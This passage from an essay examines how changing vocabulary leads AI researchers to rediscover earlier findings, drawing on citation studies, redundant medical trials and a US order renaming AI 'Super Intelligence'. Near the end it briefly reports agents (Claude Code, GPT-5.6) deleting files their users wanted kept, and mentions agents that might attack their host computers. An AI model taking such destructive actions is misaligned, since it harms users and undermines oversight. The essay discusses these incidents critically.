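The labels are also uncertain because Roytburg and Miller, after using a language model to remove irrelevant papers, sorted the rest by keyword. They treated "explainability" as a safety term and "human-in-the-loop" as an ethics term. A study of how banks explain loan refusals could therefore count as partly safety research, although its tradition goes back to credit scoring and MYCIN.

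Co-authorship shows who works together but not what they read. Roytburg and Miller acknowledged this and described their result as a measure of social and institutional separation, which doesn't rule out an exchange of ideas. Hutchinson and Mitchell, for example, learned a great deal from the test researchers of the 1970s without writing a paper with any of them.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh gathered 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from research labs and individual researchers. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to rate how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement".

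Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the ratings can't show an author's intentions. A technical paper on image recognition may have no reason to discuss workplace surveillance. The disengagement category also includes papers that cite the other field in passing. A better measure is the share of papers that never refer to the other field, which is 75% for ethics papers and 60% for safety papers. The remaining papers show some awareness of it.

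The ratings are moderately reliable. To check the model, the two researchers rated 272 of the papers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed some of their own ratings. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check because the model's reasons had influenced the researchers' ratings.

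Even perfect measurements of the divide between safety and ethics research would be of little use for studying rediscovery, because that divide doesn't separate newer work from older work. When computer scientists repeated Cole's definition in 2016, both the earlier and the later work were about fairness, so closer ties between fairness and safety researchers would have made no difference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cited the 1994 paper on softbots, but that paper came from research on planning, not ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in one field may "rediscover" concepts from the other without citing them, but they didn't count how often this happens.

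### A direct test

None of these studies measures whether people who reached the same finding as earlier work knew about that work. To find out, researchers would have to start from particular findings instead of whole fields.

Researchers could start by drawing 50 findings at random from old textbooks and review articles, since a list of famous rediscoveries would make rediscovery look normal. Each finding would need to be specific enough to check, such as "people who monitor a reliable automatic system become worse at taking over from it" rather than "human oversight is difficult."

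They would then look for later papers that reach or depend on the same finding. Searching for the old terms would miss the papers that matter most, so a language model could search by meaning and shortlist candidates. Two specialists would decide whether each match was real without seeing the paper's references. Knowing that a paper cites Bainbridge makes it easier to see Bainbridge's idea in it. The list should also include false matches, such as papers that use "autonomy" in unrelated senses. Specialists who accept many of these are probably reading modern ideas into old texts, the mistake Merton warned about.

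The researchers would only then check whether each paper cites the original, a later review that describes it, or neither. They should also record whether the paper used the earlier finding or just mentioned it, as *Concrete Problems* did with the softbot paper.

A missing citation doesn't settle whether later researchers knew the earlier work because, as Merton observed, people stop citing ideas that everyone knows. It would help to send these researchers a short list of old papers and ask which ones they knew when they wrote their own. The list should include one or two invented titles to identify people who claim to know every paper.

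Suppose the study finds 20 later papers for each of the 50 findings, or 1,000 in total. Of these, 300 cite the original, 150 cite a review and 550 cite neither. If the survey shows that researchers who already knew the finding wrote 220 of those 550 papers, the other 330 are probably rediscoveries. That is 33% of all the papers, whereas counting only citations would have given 55%.

The result would need a comparison, because researchers also fail to cite old work when its name hasn't changed. Half of the 50 findings could still go by their original terms. If rediscovery were as common among these as among the renamed findings, new labels would be an unlikely cause of it.

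Another comparison, from fairness research, is how often papers that use "equality of opportunity" cited Cole before and after 2019, when Hutchinson and Mitchell published their account of the 1970s definitions. If papers cited Cole much more often afterward, many of the earlier authors probably hadn't known about Cole's work. If citations hardly changed, either few people read the 2019 account or authors had other reasons for leaving Cole out.

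The study would be feasible. If two specialists each spent half an hour per paper, matching the 1,000 papers would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work for one person.

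## What changing vocabulary costs and what it brings

Counting rediscoveries would show how often researchers repeat earlier work, but not how much harm this does. New names could do harm in at least four ways. Researchers may spend time and money on questions that others have already answered. A finding may take longer to reach the people who could use it. A law may fail to cover a system because of how its drafters defined its scope. And when a government renames or closes an institution, staff may leave and records may become harder to find. The evidence for these harms is uneven, and the best measurements of duplicated research come from medicine.

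### Repeated trials in medicine

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials on the same question, so it also shows which earlier trials each new report could have cited. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research in reports* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) used 227 meta-analyses to check the citations of 1,523 trials. The median report cited only 21% of the trials published more than a year before it. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited just one.

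A reporter called this "citation amnesia" about 18 months before the paper appeared, according to Science News' *Citation-amnesia paper published*. Singh and colleagues used almost the same phrase for AI research in 2023.

Robinson and Goodman acknowledged that researchers may have considered trials they didn't cite. Trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery, are stronger evidence of duplication. Fergusson and co-authors (2005) combined 64 trials in the order they appeared, recalculating the result after each one. By the 12th, in June 1992, the combined result clearly showed that aprotinin greatly reduced the need for blood transfusions. Researchers reported another 52 trials anyway. The share of earlier reports that new ones cited fell from a high of 33% to 10%, according to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*.

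Some of the later research had a point. Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, agreed that the question about bleeding was probably settled by 1992, but pointed out that the effect on deaths was still unknown. None of the 51 randomised trials Rosén examined was large enough to detect a difference in deaths. A big trial eventually found about 50% more deaths with aprotinin than with alternative drugs, and aprotinin came off the market. The question of deaths was important, but dozens more small trials were a poor way to answer it.

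Jia, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials*, estimated the harm such trials did to patients. They found 983 trials in mainland China that compared a now-standard treatment for a serious type of heart attack with a placebo or no treatment. They counted 775 of these as redundant because they were still recruiting patients more than a year after Chinese guidelines had made the treatment routine. They estimated 1,091 extra deaths among patients who went without the treatment in the redundant trials. Most of the trials had weak or poorly described methods, so the estimate is rough.

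New vocabulary can't explain much of this, because aprotinin was called aprotinin throughout. Researchers evidently overlook a lot of earlier work even when its name stays the same, so it would be a mistake to blame every missing citation in AI research on a change of label.

### Why AI has no such measure

The medical calculations were possible because many trials had tested the same treatment for the same purpose, and because either the combined result or a guideline established a date after which another trial was unnecessary.

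AI studies rarely measure the same outcome or test the same system. Suppose three teams test whether people notice an agent's mistakes, one with an email assistant, one with a coding agent and one with a shopping agent. Each team counts different mistakes, so an average of their results would mean little. The systems also change, so repeating a test can be worthwhile. A result about a 2024 language model may not hold for a 2026 one, whereas the drug aprotinin was the same chemical in 2002 as in 1987.

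Mathematical findings are an exception because they don't go out of date, so nobody needed to work out Nancy Cole's 1973 definition of fairness again in 2016. To adapt Jia and colleagues' method, someone could treat Hutchinson and Mitchell's 2019 comparison as the guideline, allow a year for people to read it, and count later papers that present a 1970s definition as new. Such duplicates would probably waste some research time, which is far less serious than withholding a treatment from heart patients.

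Reviving a refuted claim is worse. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) cited AI research that tries to predict sexual orientation, political views or criminality from photographs of faces. This work relies on physiognomy, the discredited idea that people's appearance reveals their character. A researcher who thinks of the task as image classification might never search for "physiognomy" and so miss the refutations. Olteanu and colleagues warned that communities that mainly read their own work can develop separate terminology and lose track of where their central claims came from. They argued from examples, though, and didn't measure how often this happens or how much of it is due to terminology.

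### Delays with other causes

Long delays between a finding and its use are common, but it is hard to find one that a new label caused. Robodebt, the most expensive case, began seven years after Citron's warning. Officials had also received legal advice about this particular scheme, so a change in vocabulary doesn't explain why they went ahead.

Aprotinin is a similar case. By 2006, observational studies had linked the drug to extra deaths. Rosén thinks regulators had seen these studies but were slow to act because they trusted the small randomised trials more.

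The approval prompts in Claude Code are a more plausible case. A team that knew Bainbridge's work might have tested sooner whether users notice dangerous commands. But Anthropic had already noticed that its users were approving almost everything, and it couldn't replace the prompts until it had an automated check that worked well enough.

### "Super Intelligence" and the legal definition

New York City's hiring law leaves out many tools because its definition is narrow, and a different name for the tools would not have changed that.

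The US federal government has since put a new label on an old definition. On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other documents. The order does not cover statutes. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term as whatever federal law already counted as artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards objectives that people have set. No system gained or lost legal coverage. The definition arguably even includes a credit scorecard running on a computer, which an agency would now have to call Super Intelligence.

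The legal position could still change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. If Congress adopted a definition limited to systems that outperform humans, laws using it would not cover most of the software that now decides on loans, jobs and benefits.

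For now, the main drawback of changing vocabulary is confusion. AI researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Agencies also use the old and new terms together. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

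In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects the order to cause terminology problems for organisations' governance programmes. A bank that follows both federal guidance and state law, for example, has to recognise two terms for the same software. Anyone searching federal documents for a policy on AI will also need both terms. This is a nuisance, but it is too soon to tell whether the order will lead people to overlook older documents.

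### Renamed and closed institutions

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both changes dropped the word "safety", which suggests a change in priorities, but a new name doesn't show that an institution has lost staff or knowledge. The British institute was still testing models for dangerous behaviour in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. To measure a loss, researchers would need to compare staff lists before and after the renaming and check whether later evaluations still used earlier tests and results.

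An institution's work can survive even when the institution closes. The Civil Aeronautics Board shut at the start of 1985, less than two months after its ban on biased flight rankings took effect. The Department of Transportation took over the rules, which lasted until 2004. The lessons of the MYCIN project also outlived it because the team recorded them in a book.

In both cases the important information was public. Organisations that evaluate AI models may lose more, because much of what they learn is confidential. If METR closed, for instance, nobody could use a published report to recover the examples Anthropic had shown it privately.

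### One system under several names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether a system's name affects what people think of it. In their first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated the system it described. They thought "artificial intelligence" was more complex than an "automated system", less controllable than a "computer program" and more capable than an "algorithm". But when Langer and colleagues asked how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, the term made no significant difference.

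In the second experiment, 622 people read about either a factory where a system assigned maintenance work or a call centre where it evaluated employees. Some read about a human manager instead of a system. For the rest, Langer and colleagues changed only the system's name. The table shows how much the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, varied between the six names.

| | Fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
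| Evaluating call centre employees | 3.00 to 4.05 | 2.48 to 3.67 |
| Assigning maintenance work | 5.56 to 5.91 | 4.60 to 5.28 |

The task affected people's ratings more than the name did, and the name had a larger effect for the task that people already disliked. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for evaluating employees but the least favourable for assigning work. On a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just, the name had no significant effect.

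Changing vocabulary makes studies harder to compare. An earlier study by Lee found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four names people trusted it significantly less than the manager. Two teams could therefore get different results for the same system because they called it different things. However, one of those four names was "algorithm", the word Lee used, so terminology can't fully explain why the two studies differed.

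Participants knew very little about the system except its name, and Langer and colleagues thought that extra information, such as how accurate it was, might weaken the effect. They measured opinions of the system but not whether people would rely on it. Their work predates ChatGPT, so people's associations with "AI" have probably changed. Still, it suggests that just by choosing a different word for a system that judges people, an agency could make the public more or less willing to accept it.

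### What new terms can do

A new term might attract money and people. McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" partly for this reason, but that doesn't show that the name worked. Langer and colleagues mention reports that many European companies falsely claimed to use AI, which at least suggests that they thought the label was valuable. A better test would be to send funders proposals that differ only in the label, as in résumé studies of hiring.

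A new term can also help people drop a wrong assumption. "Automated decision-making" encourages lawyers to look for a decision, which fits poorly with an agent that takes 500 small steps. The field of AI security, however, changed its scope without needing a new term. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), "AI security" once referred mainly to tricking or corrupting narrow programs such as image classifiers. It now also covers the theft of models and the containment of agents that might attack the computers they run on.

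Sometimes one term covers too much. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) found three different goals under the name "alignment": doing a task reliably, not making harmful social trends worse, and not taking control away from humans. These goals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but it also makes the model more capable, which may worry someone whose main fear is AI taking control. More specific terms would make that disagreement easier to see. This is a good argument for new vocabulary, but it is conceptual. Jha and colleagues didn't test whether researchers make better choices when they use the narrower terms.

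Rediscovery can be useful as independent confirmation. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a study of it comes out positive 80% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. One positive study raises the probability to about 94%, and a second, independent one raises it to 99.6%. A third adds less than half a percentage point. The first repetition therefore adds much more certainty than later ones, and the 775 redundant heart trials could add almost none.

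Fairness research has an example of this benefit. Chouldechova and others used a different method from Darlington's and also found that definitions of fairness conflict, which is good evidence that the conflict wasn't a quirk of Darlington's correlations. But nobody could count this as confirmation until someone noticed that the two sets of results were related.

### Ways to keep earlier findings in use

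Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts what would most improve AI security. A standard taxonomy (an agreed set of terms and definitions) ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but wasn't in the top ten for importance. The experts seem to have seen it as a modest, fairly inexpensive improvement. Several of the report's authors work for companies that could profit from some of its recommendations, such as security testing, but this conflict of interest is less of a concern for a taxonomy.

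The report proposes surveying how different communities use the same words and creating an online glossary that would record multiple meanings of a term where they exist. It also suggests checking AI laws for ambiguous terms, which could help with definitions like New York's. It warns against standardising terms too early, because some disputes about words reflect real disagreements. The fairness research of the 1970s supports this warning, since it stalled despite precise definitions.

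A glossary of current terms also wouldn't lead readers to older work unless it included the older names. The entry for "equality of opportunity", for example, would need to mention Cole and 1973. Even a very good index doesn't ensure that researchers cite earlier work. The US National Library of Medicine labels papers with standard subject terms so that researchers can find them whatever words the authors used, yet the median trial report still cited only about a fifth of its predecessors.

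Medicine later improved by at least one measure. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* examined 4,003 trials and found that the share citing a systematic review, which tries to gather all the evidence on a question, rose from 35.5% in 2007–08 to 71.8% from 2020 onward. This shows that researchers' habits can change within 15 years, though not why this one spread. Fergusson and co-authors had recommended that journals and ethics boards require a proper search for earlier evidence. AI conferences could do the same for papers that claim a new definition or method, and ask authors to list the older terms they searched for. Reviewers would have to check those lists, or authors might treat them as a formality.

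Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked sharing information about incidents much higher, second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. An incident database could get around changing labels by recording what happened in plain words, such as "software deleted files that its user wanted to keep". That description would fit both the danger Weld and Etzioni wrote about in 1994 and the deletions by Claude Code in 2025 and GPT-5.6 in 2026. But the Claude Code incident was already public when GPT-5.6 came out, and similar deletions happened anyway. A database is useful only if developers turn its entries into tests that new models must pass before release.

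Researchers from different fields could also work together on a shared problem. By contrast, Jha and colleagues suggested separate conferences and groups of reviewers for different ideas of alignment. Reviewers would then understand the goals of the papers they judged, but safety and ethics researchers, who already collaborate mostly within their own communities, might see even less of one another's work.

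Permissions for AI agents would be a good subject for joint work, since the experts ranked them third for importance and psychologists have studied the same difficulty in control rooms for decades. One open question is whether people read approval prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. Psychologists who study vigilance know how to design an experiment to test this, and AI companies have the agents and users to run it.
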